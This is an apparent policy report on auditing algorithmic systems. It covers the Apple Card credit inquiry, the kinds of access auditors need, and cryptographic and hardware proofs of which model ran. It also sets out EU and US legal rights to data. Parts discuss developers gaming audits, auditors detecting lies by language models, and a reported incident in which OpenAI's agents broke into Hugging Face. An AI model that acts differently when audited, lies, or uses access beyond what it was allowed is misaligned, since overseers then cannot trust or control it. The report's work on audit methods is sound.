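An auditor can start by getting records from someone other than the firm, such as customers' receipts or a bank's list of withdrawals. The Post Office compared Horizon's data with figures from banks and other clients, and it issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts every year from 2006. Not all were due to bugs, but so many mismatches were a good reason to doubt that a shortfall meant theft. A firm can also give an outsider a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, so anyone can later check whether the firm has altered them.

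Auditors should also keep the timing of their tests secret, which would make it harder for a firm to behave well only during an audit. Secret timing wouldn't have stopped Volkswagen, whose software recognised the test procedure, so auditors need to vary the procedure too. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers it would add tests designed to find such software and declined to tell them what the tests were. Researchers running a long study of a social feed also need a dated list of the changes the platform made during the study.

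The most direct check is to compare the answers an auditor gets with those ordinary users get. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) recommends this for platforms that give regulators a special channel for requesting data. If a firm manipulates only that channel, the data it provides there will contradict what its public website shows, although the auditor has to know how closely the two should normally agree.

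In the lending example, the auditor could ask women who had been refused loans to donate their applications, then submit the same details through the audit channel. The lender refuses 60 of every 100 women but approves ten of those 60 when it thinks an auditor is asking. Each resubmitted application has a one in six chance of being approved, so 17 of them would give the auditor a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one approval. The lender could avoid this by looking up each woman's earlier application and repeating its decision, but the audit would then show the bias the lender was trying to hide.

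## What access does each kind of accusation require?

The access an outsider needs depends on the claim they want to settle. Two receipts can show that two people got different results, but receipts can't show the firm's motive, however many there are. The table uses a dispute over the Apple Card, a credit card that some customers said gave women less credit than men.

| Claim | Least access that can usually settle it | In the Apple Card dispute |
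|---|---|---|
| Two people got different results | Outputs, from users' own records or test accounts | The credit limits of a husband and wife |
| A particular factor caused the difference | Controlled inputs that vary only that factor, or server-side records of each decision | Both spouses' credit files and the bank's reasons |
| The system treats a whole group differently | Records of all users or a random sample, including who belongs to the group | Data on nearly 400,000 applicants |
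| The difference has no good reason | The same records, plus what happened afterwards | Records of who repaid their debts |
| The firm intended it | Experiment plans, change logs or internal messages | Several thousand pages of company records |
| The firm didn't tell users | What the firm told them, and what the system did | Advertisements and customer service replies |
| The firm ran the program it named | A proof or signed hardware record tied to each result | Nobody raised this |

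An admission by the firm can settle most of these claims with less access, as when Apple admitted slowing down some iPhones. Testing outputs may not be enough if the firm can recognise the tester and change the system's answers.

### The Apple Card accusations

Apple launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs, the issuing bank, decided who got one and how much they could borrow. In November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times that of his wife, Jamie Hansson. They filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score, according to *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (Telford, 2019). Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, and dozens of other people described similar experiences.

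A Fortune journalist then asked her husband to apply, as Wieczner and Morris (2019) recount in *The Apple Card’s Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women’s Credit Limits*. He got a limit of $7,500 and she had $20,000, although their credit scores were almost identical. Her result shows that the card didn't always favour husbands, but it is little evidence about the average. If wives got the lower limit in 60 percent of couples, husbands could still get it in the other 40 percent.

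Goldman said it did not know applicants' sex or marital status, but RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) pointed out that a model can disadvantage women without using sex as an input. Goldman told Fortune that many people with surprisingly low limits had only supplementary cards on a spouse's account, so they had little credit history of their own. If more wives than husbands were in that position, a rule based on credit history would lower women's limits.

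An algorithm audit has to hold constant everything except the trait being tested. The Hanssons' comparison, which RAND also called a tidy example of such an audit, may not have met that requirement, because a married couple can share all their money and still have very different credit files.

### What New York's regulator found

The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, could demand records that no customer could see. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department reviewed several thousand pages from Apple and Goldman, met both companies and interviewed people who had complained. It also obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied for the card between its launch and the first accusations.

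The department used regression, a statistical method, to estimate from these data how much men's and women's results differed after adjusting for other factors. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination, such as a policy of judging women by a different standard, or of unlawful "disparate impact", where a neutral policy harms one group without an adequate justification.

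At the department's request, Goldman also explained its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator. The reasons included credit scores, debts, income and missed payments, and they appeared consistent with the bank's written policy. In couples who complained, the spouses typically had different credit scores, and in some cases only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

The customers were right that nobody would explain their limits. US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for offering a low limit. Goldman also made customers wait six months before appealing, a rule it dropped after the publicity. The department criticised this lack of transparency and the poor customer service.

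These findings are strong evidence that Goldman did not set a lower limit for a woman than for a man with the same credit file. The department had data on the whole group of applicants and, unlike the bank or the angriest customers, had no obvious stake in the answer.

### What the inquiry left open

The published report gives no figure for the remaining difference between men and women, no margin of error and no list of the factors in the regression. It also doesn't explain how the department knew applicants' sex, which Goldman had not recorded. US mortgage lenders must collect this information, but other consumer lenders generally aren't allowed to, as *Awareness in Practice* (2019) explains. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) notes an exception for lenders testing themselves for discrimination. Auditors often guess applicants' sex from first names, which can hide a real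 difference. Guessing race can do the same in audits of ads.

The method has a more basic problem. Suppose a lender allows $1,000 of credit for every year of borrowing in the applicant's own name. Men average ten years and women five, so their average limits are $10,000 and $5,000. A regression that adjusts for years of borrowing will find no difference between men and women, because everyone with the same history gets the same limit. But if women with five years of history repay as reliably as men with ten, the lender is underrating women.

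An auditor can find that kind of error only by looking at how the loans turned out. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, did this for another American lender, which gave them data on 79,251 personal loans from 2019, including every variable in its underwriting model. They reasoned that if a lender judges risk accurately and charges accordingly, its loans to men and women should be about equally profitable. The lender earned 9.1 percent a year on loans to women and 8.3 percent on loans to men, which suggests that it charged women too much for the risk they posed.

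If the lender wanted a higher return from riskier customers, the gap would be more puzzling, because men were the riskier group and the lender's own targets for them were higher. Coots and colleagues traced the gap partly to a model that overestimated women's risk. Even they lacked an important record, the lender's actual risk scores, which it withheld, so they trained their own model on the same variables.

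Their result shows what a similar inquiry into the Apple Card would have needed, though it isn't evidence that Goldman made the same mistake. The department's report doesn't mention repayments, although it came out after customers had been using the card for more than a year.

Federal regulators now have less reason to look for such errors. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from the main federal regulation on equal credit, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the rule is being challenged in court, with written arguments due to continue into January 2027.

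The inquiry also cleared the card of just one accusation. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, later ordered Goldman to pay $64.8 million in penalties and compensation, partly for misleading customers about payment plans for Apple devices.

### The main forms of access

Test accounts are usually the easiest way to find a cause, because the tester controls the inputs, but they would have been little use here. Applying for credit under a false identity can be a crime, and the form did not ask for the applicant's sex, so testers could have indicated it only through a first name. Users' own records were easy to get, but they came mostly from people with a grievance.

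Sampled logs can avoid that bias without exposing everyone's data. If a bank approves about half its applicants, a random sample of 5,000 men and 5,000 women would measure the gap in approval rates to within about 2 percentage points. Data on 200,000 of each would narrow this to about 0.3 points, which is seldom worth handing over 40 times as many people's records. Samples are much worse at detecting rare faults. A bug that affects one person in 10,000 would probably appear once or not at all in the sample of 10,000.

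Experiment records include the list of who got which version and the plan written beforehand. The list can establish a cause, and the plan is often good evidence of intent because it records what the firm hoped to improve. For example, if the plan was to test how much more customers would pay, the firm would find it hard to deny that aim.

Source code and model weights can show how a system works, but only if they come with the settings in use, which X left out of its release. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was in the harness, so investigators would have needed the logs and system prompts of the running service to find it, and the weights would not have helped. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls access to such logs and prompts "grey-box" access. Other researchers use the same term for partial access to a model's internal calculations, so an agreement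 to give auditors grey-box access could mean either.

In a secure research room, outsiders study sensitive material on the firm's premises or on computers it controls, and take away only results that someone has checked. The conditions matter as much as the room. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

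A regulator can combine all these forms of access and compel a firm to cooperate, but the public still has to rely on what the regulator publishes. Similarly, the people who sued EA over its football games learned more than they could show anyone else.

### Are a model's outputs enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to ask a model questions and read its answers. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors may never find the rare one that triggers a failure. They also can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions and leave the underlying fault in place.

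Casper and colleagues want auditors to have "white-box" access to a model's weights and internal calculations. Auditors could then calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. They could also retrain the model slightly to see whether it still has abilities its developer tried to remove.

One of their examples, testing whether a model panders to users' politics, is close to the accusations in this report. An auditor who sees only outputs can only collect examples and look for a pattern, but white-box access would let them test whether the model's internal calculations differ detectably between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. Finding no difference would be stronger evidence against pandering than any list of balanced answers, although a better method might still find one.

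"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the results of the firm's own tests. For accusations of unfairness, this is often more useful than access to the model's weights, because a memo might show why a manager approved a change and the weights can't.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend output access as the necessary minimum. It provides evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model and carries less risk for the firm. They also say that its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That is too optimistic, because Uber's Greyball gave some officials outputs that ordinary customers never saw.

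Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated three kinds of audit to test how much an auditor benefits from access. In each, they trained a small program to act as the auditor and varied its size, how many answers it received and how much of the model's internals it could access.

In the fairness audit, the auditor estimated the gap between average predictions for two groups in each of 1,650 simple models built for the study. With a reasonably large auditor program, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, and more outputs let the auditor estimate those averages more accurately.

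The second audit looked for a developer that dishonestly answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many answers it had. When given one false answer and one honest one, an auditor with full access could tell which was which about 70 percent of the time.

The third audit tried to detect lies by four large language models. By the same measure, an auditor with 3,000 conversations and no internal access scored 90 percent. One with 100 conversations and access to one internal layer scored 92 percent, and one with 3,000 conversations and that access scored 98 percent. But auditors that scored 99 percent on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged 67 percent on other kinds, so a high score from an audit with internal access may not apply to another accusation.

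These were small or artificial tests, and a firm that fakes its answers might fake the internal records too. Still, the tests suggest that Casper and colleagues are right about deception and hidden faults, but that a regulator who wants to measure unequal treatment should usually ask for more data before asking for the weights.

### Proving which program ran

Cryptography can sometimes replace trust in a firm's records. The simplest method, a commit-and-reveal draw, could have protected the buyers of Nexon's Cubes.

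1. The game's server picks a secret random number and sends the player a cryptographic commitment to it.
2. The player's device sends back a random number of its own.
3. The game combines the two by a published formula into a result from 0 to 999. Anything below 18 wins, which makes the odds 1.8 percent.
4. The server reveals its secret number, and the player checks it against the commitment and repeats the calculation.

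The server can't change its number after seeing the player's, and the player can't predict the result. If Nexon had secretly cut the odds from 1.8 percent to 1 percent, results from 10 to 17 would have lost when they should have won. A single such loss would have been proof, and a player would have had an 80 percent chance of catching one within about 200 Cubes, compared with about 1,850 for the statistical test. The calculations require very little computing power. They prove that the game followed its published odds, but not that the odds were reasonable.

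An auditor can check a firm's log by sampling it. The firm first commits to the whole log, and the auditor then draws record numbers at random and compares those records with customers' receipts. If the firm had falsified 1 percent of the records, checking about 300 would probably turn up at least one false record.

A firm that has committed to a hosted model's weights can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that those weights produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. For each answer, proof software turns the model's calculation into equations that link each intermediate result to the next. The firm commits to the intermediate results and must then show that they satisfy random combinations of the equations, a check that almost certainly fails if any step is false. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately, so many computers can share the work. The customer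 checks that the weights match the model the firm announced.

Checking a proof is cheap but producing one is slow, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains. The available figures come from different systems and hardware:

| Method | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose system, for one token from a model with 7 billion parameters | 44 minutes | Not given |
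| zkLLM, for one run of a model of the same size | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| A faster check with weaker guarantees | About 6 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds |
| zkLLMPoT, for one evaluation of a trained model | 41–59 seconds | Under half a second |

The first figure is from *DiFR* (2025), which also cites an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. The next two are from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Its faster method commits to all the intermediate results but reveals only those along one path through the model, and relies on the assumption that a different calculation would leave visibly different results. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training rather than every step, so the work it requires doesn't grow with the length of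 the training.

A firm could commit to all its answers, then prove only a few that a customer picks at random afterwards. If it had used a cheaper model for 10 percent of answers, 29 proofs would give a 95 percent chance of catching the firm. At zkLLM's speed, proving 29 single runs would take about three hours, though proving full answers from today's largest models would take far longer.

Hardware attestation is much faster, because the program runs at close to normal speed. The main costs are suitable chips and engineering. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the chip loads a program into a protected area, it calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with the key. A customer can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one the firm published. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have extracted keys from some of these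 chips. The signed fingerprint also has to be tied to the customer's session, or the firm could show them a fingerprint from one machine and answer from another.

Both methods cover only what the firm includes. If it commits to a model's weights but not to the system prompt or reasoning effort, it can change either of those to make the answers worse, and the proof will still verify.

Proof that a firm ran a certain program also doesn't show that the program is fair. If Goldman had attached a perfect proof to every credit limit, the Hanssons could have confirmed that the same program had set both their limits without using their sex. But Goldman had already told them roughly that, and their complaint was about the program's effect on women. In the loans that Coots and colleagues studied, adding sex to the model would have corrected its errors about women, but US law forbids this. A proof that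 the lender ignored sex would have confirmed the omission that made its model less accurate.

### Why firms refuse, and what might satisfy them

In January 2022 a researcher asked New York's regulator for the Apple Card data, including each applicant's sex, race, age, income, credit score and limit. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) reprints the regulator's letter refusing the request. The regulator said it could not find a record containing all those variables. It had a spreadsheet with some of them, but withheld it because competitors could use it to work out how Goldman judged applicants, the law keeps such investigations confidential, and the spreadsheet contained personal details such as dates of birth.

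These are good reasons not to publish the spreadsheet, but weaker reasons to hide the regression results. The department had already published its conclusion, and a table showing the size of the difference and its margin of error would not have identified any applicant and would probably have revealed little about Goldman's methods.

Outsiders could also analyse private data without seeing it. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors write tests using mock data and a mock model, and the firm then runs the tests on the real ones. Someone would still have to check that the results didn't identify anyone, and auditors would need a way to confirm that the firm had run their tests on the right data.

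Firms worry that outsiders will copy their models. Even ordinary API access lets people train imitations on a model's answers, as Goyal and colleagues note, so deeper access could make theft easier. Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors an interface that runs almost any analysis while the weights stay on the firm's servers. Keeping the weights secret this way is hard, because an auditor could reconstruct them from some combinations of harmless-looking results. They suggest letting firms challenge particular requests and having someone else decide.

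For the most sensitive material, auditors could work on site under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, as financial auditors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency is another precedent for on-site work, with more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that AI firms already take a similar risk of leaks with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

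One objection to access is that people who know a system's rules can get around them. Publishing a lender's exact fraud checks would help fraudsters, and publishing a feed's spam rules would help spammers. This is a strong reason not to publish the rules, but a weak reason to withhold them from a few auditors who must keep them secret. Those auditors could report publicly how the rules affect different groups without revealing the thresholds.

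*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders still have very limited access to the leading AI developers' model internals, training data and internal test results, and that this access depends on what each developer chooses to allow.

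## What access does the law give outsiders?

As of December 2026, European law gives outsiders several ways to obtain a firm's records. Each is open only to certain people or covers only certain firms, and a firm that resists can delay for years. American law grants few such rights, and mostly determines how much risk outsiders take when they collect evidence themselves.

| Right | Who can use it | What they get | Time limit |
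|---|---|---|---|
| Public data (EU Digital Services Act) | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Posts and other public data from the largest platforms | No fixed limit |
| Internal data (EU Digital Services Act) | Researchers approved by a regulator | Records such as recommendation data and test results | 80 working days for the regulator's decision, then a period it sets |
| Personal data (GDPR) | People whose data a firm holds | A copy of their own records | One month, or three for complex requests |
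| Explanation of an automated decision (GDPR) | People the decision significantly affects | The logic behind it | The same |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through apps, where national law has caught up | How automated systems affect their work and pay, and a review of decisions | Two weeks for an answer to a request for review |
| New York's pricing law | Shoppers | A notice that an algorithm used their data | Immediate |

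### Researchers and the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, there are now 28 of these. They include Facebook, X and TikTok, but not Uber.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers studying "systemic risks" in the EU two ways to get data from platforms. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that they can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, or ask a regulator to approve access to internal data. The systemic risks listed in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, human rights and health. Someone who only wants to know why their own posts lost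 readers can't use Article 40.

Public data can show that an account's views have fallen, but not whether the platform limited them. Even this data can be hard to get. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data (European Commission, *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). X's terms had barred researchers from collecting the data themselves, and its process for applying for access was full of obstacles (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

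*EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the first decision that a company had broken the DSA. The decision came almost two years after the Commission opened its investigation, and X then had 90 working days just to submit a plan for fixing the problems with data access and the ad archive. X has challenged the decision in court. Because the Commission ruled on what X let researchers see, the decision is not evidence of whether X's ranking favours anyone.

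Delays in getting access to data can ruin a study. In February 2025, 17 days before Germany's election, a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to public data about the campaign. X contested the order.

Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reports that the second route opened on 29 October 2025, when a set of detailed rules called a delegated act came into force. This route covers data that users never see. Under the rules, researchers can request data such as the information a platform uses to personalise recommendations and the results of its A/B tests. They could use the test results to find out which part of a ranking system caused a political tilt like the one on Twitter.

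A researcher applies through an online portal to the regulator in the country where the platform has its European headquarters. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator then has 15 days to decide whether to change the request.

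The first decision can take 80 working days, so someone who applied on the opening day might have waited until late February 2026 for the platform to receive a request. How often applications will succeed is still unclear. Researchers who had advised on the rules warned in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) that significant barriers remained. In a September 2026 talk, summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the social scientist Katrin Weller called Article 40 helpful but imperfect.

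The new route still improves on Facebook's earlier partnership with academics, which was voluntary. Platforms now have to document the data they share, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Proper documentation might have revealed sooner that Facebook had left about half of its American users out of the data. But the platform still prepares the data, so researchers need a way to check that nothing is missing.

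Regulators have broader powers and can make a platform explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms, according to the act as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. The public gets less detail, mainly from the yearly risk assessments and outside audits that Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Each platform writes its own assessment and pays its own auditor, so these reports have some of the same weaknesses as the review of Meta's ad system.

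### What individuals can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets anyone ask a firm for a copy of their personal data. Worker Info Exchange relied on this right to help drivers get the records used in the Oxford-led study. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. People subject to such a decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

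Three linked rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023 show what these rights can yield. British drivers had asked Uber how it matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated ratings. Uber gave them only a general description of the data, as a PDF. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the court ordered Uber to provide the data within a month in a form that software could read. It also said the information must be complete enough for drivers to understand or challenge a decision. In the second case, drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, had asked about a score that estimated their probability of fraud, a profile of their earnings and how Ola allocated trips. WageIndicator records that they won a similar order.

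The third case concerned drivers Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed each case, so the decisions weren't fully automated. The court found that these reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. Without this part of the ruling, a firm could avoid its duty to explain an algorithm's decisions by having someone click "approve" on each one. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

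These drivers waited much longer than the one-month limit. A lower court had refused most of their requests in March 2021, including the one about pricing, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. In October 2023, six months after the appeal, a court found that Uber still hadn't complied in the case of two dismissed drivers. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, Eurofound reports.

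In February 2025, the EU's highest court clarified what counts as an explanation. The case involved a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that a firm must explain in understandable terms which data it used and how, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. It suggested that the firm could say how far different data would have changed the result.

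That suggestion could help people expose false explanations like those in the bouncer problem, because a similar applicant can check a claim as precise as "another £2,000 in savings would have got you the loan". But the GDPR doesn't give people access to other customers' records, so applicants would have to find each other.

Complaints can also lead a privacy regulator to investigate. After 171 French drivers complained, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically suspending or permanently removing drivers between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, says the regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. The fine was the second largest under EU privacy law, according to Gore-Langton (2026),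 in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. Uber has stopped the practice but appealed the fine. If the decision stands, the drivers were right that an automated system had suspended or removed them and that Uber had not told them enough about it, but the first drivers affected waited about eight years for that decision.

These rights may extend to social feeds. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that showing someone particular content could count as an automated decision, especially if it had serious consequences for them (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026). This is more useful to the person viewing a feed than to the author whose posts are missing from it.

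Under the DSA, a platform that makes an author's posts less visible because it considers them illegal or against its rules also generally has to tell the author and give reasons. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had failed to explain properly why it had restricted the account of a Dutch researcher, Danny Mekić. But a platform doesn't owe authors a reason when its ranking predicts that readers won't react to a post, so an author who receives no notice can't tell whether the platform has broken the law or the post was unpopular. According to Peers, the EU's courts haven't settled whether individuals can sue under the DSA.

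### New rights for app workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is more specific about pay and dismissal. A firm must tell people which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, which factors matter most, and how their own data or behaviour influences the result. Drivers would need this information to find out whether Uber adjusts pay to the individual. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone, and workers can demand that a human review other important decisions.

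Workers' representatives can also bring in an expert to examine the systems, and a firm with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one if the cost is reasonable. An expert could be more useful than a general description given to every worker, because the expert can ask for comparisons across many workers. From a general description, workers might learn that acceptance rates affect job offers, but not how much one driver lost by refusing two trips.

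But a description of the rule is sometimes enough to show that a system is unfair. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced workers' access to shifts after they had missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The rule was unfair because it ignored the reason for an absence, so nobody needed to compare thousands of workers to find the problem.

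EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, had counted all of these except Lithuania. They also found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have introduced parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status.

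A directive binds governments, so a courier in Germany generally can't use it against a private company until Germany passes a law. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to court, and the court may fine them, but that doesn't get a courier an explanation any sooner. Workers across the EU still have their rights under the GDPR.

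### Is it legal to test a system from outside?

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 40 or the GDPR's general right of access, so Americans depend more on test accounts, scraping (using software to collect data from web pages) and donated records. Most websites' terms of service forbid fake accounts, and many forbid scraping. For years it was unclear whether breaking those terms was a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking.

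In 2016 several researchers, including Sandvig, Mislove and Wilson, challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the case now known as *Sandvig v. Barr*. They wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by using fake job seekers and fake employers. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the act, then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. The ruling was helpful, but other courts don't have to follow it.

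The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. By this reasoning, someone who can legitimately open a web page doesn't violate the Act by using it for research. But the court left open whether limits on access have to be technical, such as a password, or can also come from a contract. An auditor who gets around a technical block is therefore at greater legal risk than one who only ignores a site's terms.

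In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites wasn't enough on its own to justify charges. Creating such accounts is almost exactly what a sock-puppet audit involves. But the guidance is a policy, so a later administration can withdraw it.

Researchers can also face private lawsuits. In 2022 the data company hiQ won an appeals court ruling that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the hacking law. Later that year a judge found that hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn by scraping and by using fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment to end the case. A court might be more lenient with an academic, since hiQ was selling a product, but few academics could comfortably risk a lawsuit.

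Firms can stop an audit without suing the researchers. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. The volunteers had agreed to share what they saw, but the researchers still needed Facebook's cooperation to continue.

AI models create the same problem, since a developer can close the account of anyone who deliberately provokes bad behaviour. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI firms promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts. One objection is that people who want to misuse a model would claim to be researchers. To prevent this, the researchers suggested letting an independent body approve testers beforehand, or judging afterwards whether testers followed rules such as reporting dangerous flaws privately.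 Such a promise would make testing safer for researchers, but it wouldn't give anyone access to a firm's records.

### Laws on personalised prices

New York has required businesses to disclose personalised pricing since November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a retail trade group's free-speech challenge. A business that sets a price with an algorithm that uses a customer's personal data must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The law exempts ride-hailing companies that use location only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration.

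Customers learn from the notice that an algorithm used their data, but not which data or whether it raised or lowered their price. Suppose a shop normally charges $10 for an item, but charges $12 to some customers because they rarely compare prices and $9 to others to win them back. Both groups would see the same notice. To learn which group they were in, they would have to compare prices with other people, as the Consumer Reports volunteers did.

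Outsiders may learn more from a missing notice than from a posted one. In New York, a business that shows a price without the notice is in effect denying that it used personal data to set the price, and the attorney general can demand the records to check. Before the law existed, silence implied no such denial. However, the notice wouldn't necessarily apply to a random price test like Instacart's.

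Connecticut and Maryland went further in 2026 by limiting personalised pricing itself, with Maryland's limit applying to groceries. Where such a limit applies, evidence that a firm used personal data to raise a price can show an illegal act, not just a missing notice. But these limits don't give customers any new records, so a regulator would still have to find out why two people saw different prices.

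### Few of these laws reach changes to AI models

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Bruns notes that the act has no category for AI models. A Commission source argued that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct people to websites, and said the Commission would have reached a different conclusion about a chatbot built into a social network, like X's Grok (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). Claude has not been designated.

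Researchers should therefore be able to request internal data about ChatGPT, but only to study systemic risks. That would probably include a study of whether its answers mislead voters, but probably not a complaint that it had become worse at programming. The designation also may not cover developers who use OpenAI's models through the API.

The GDPR could help with some complaints about hosted models. A safety flag on an account is information about an identifiable person, so a European user whom Codex switched to a weaker model has a good argument for asking OpenAI whether it had flagged them. OpenAI might refuse to reveal details that would help people evade the filter, but hiding the flag itself would be harder to justify. The same request wouldn't reveal a lower default effort or a faulty update that affected everyone, because those are facts about the service, not the user.

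EU consumer law more directly addresses the complaint that a model has got worse. Under a 2019 directive on digital services, a firm can change a subscription service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason, and the firm tells customers clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the firm must warn customers in advance, and they can cancel within 30 days.

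A European subscriber could have argued that Anthropic's lower default effort in March 2026 was a change of this kind. Anthropic could have replied that it displayed a message and that anyone could restore the old setting, which probably made the harm minor. The hidden limits in Fable 5 would have been harder to defend this way, because affected users couldn't see them or switch them off. But the limits were there from the model's release, so Anthropic could have said they were part of the product and not a change to it.

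For accidental faults, the directive puts the burden of proof on the firm. If a subscriber shows that the service is defective during the subscription, the firm has to prove that it was providing what it had promised. That could help people who can't see the server logs. They would still need a standard to hold the service to, and firms rarely promise that a model will solve a given share of programming tasks. The directive also protects only consumers, so it wouldn't have covered the professional developers who made many of the best-documented complaints about Claude Code.
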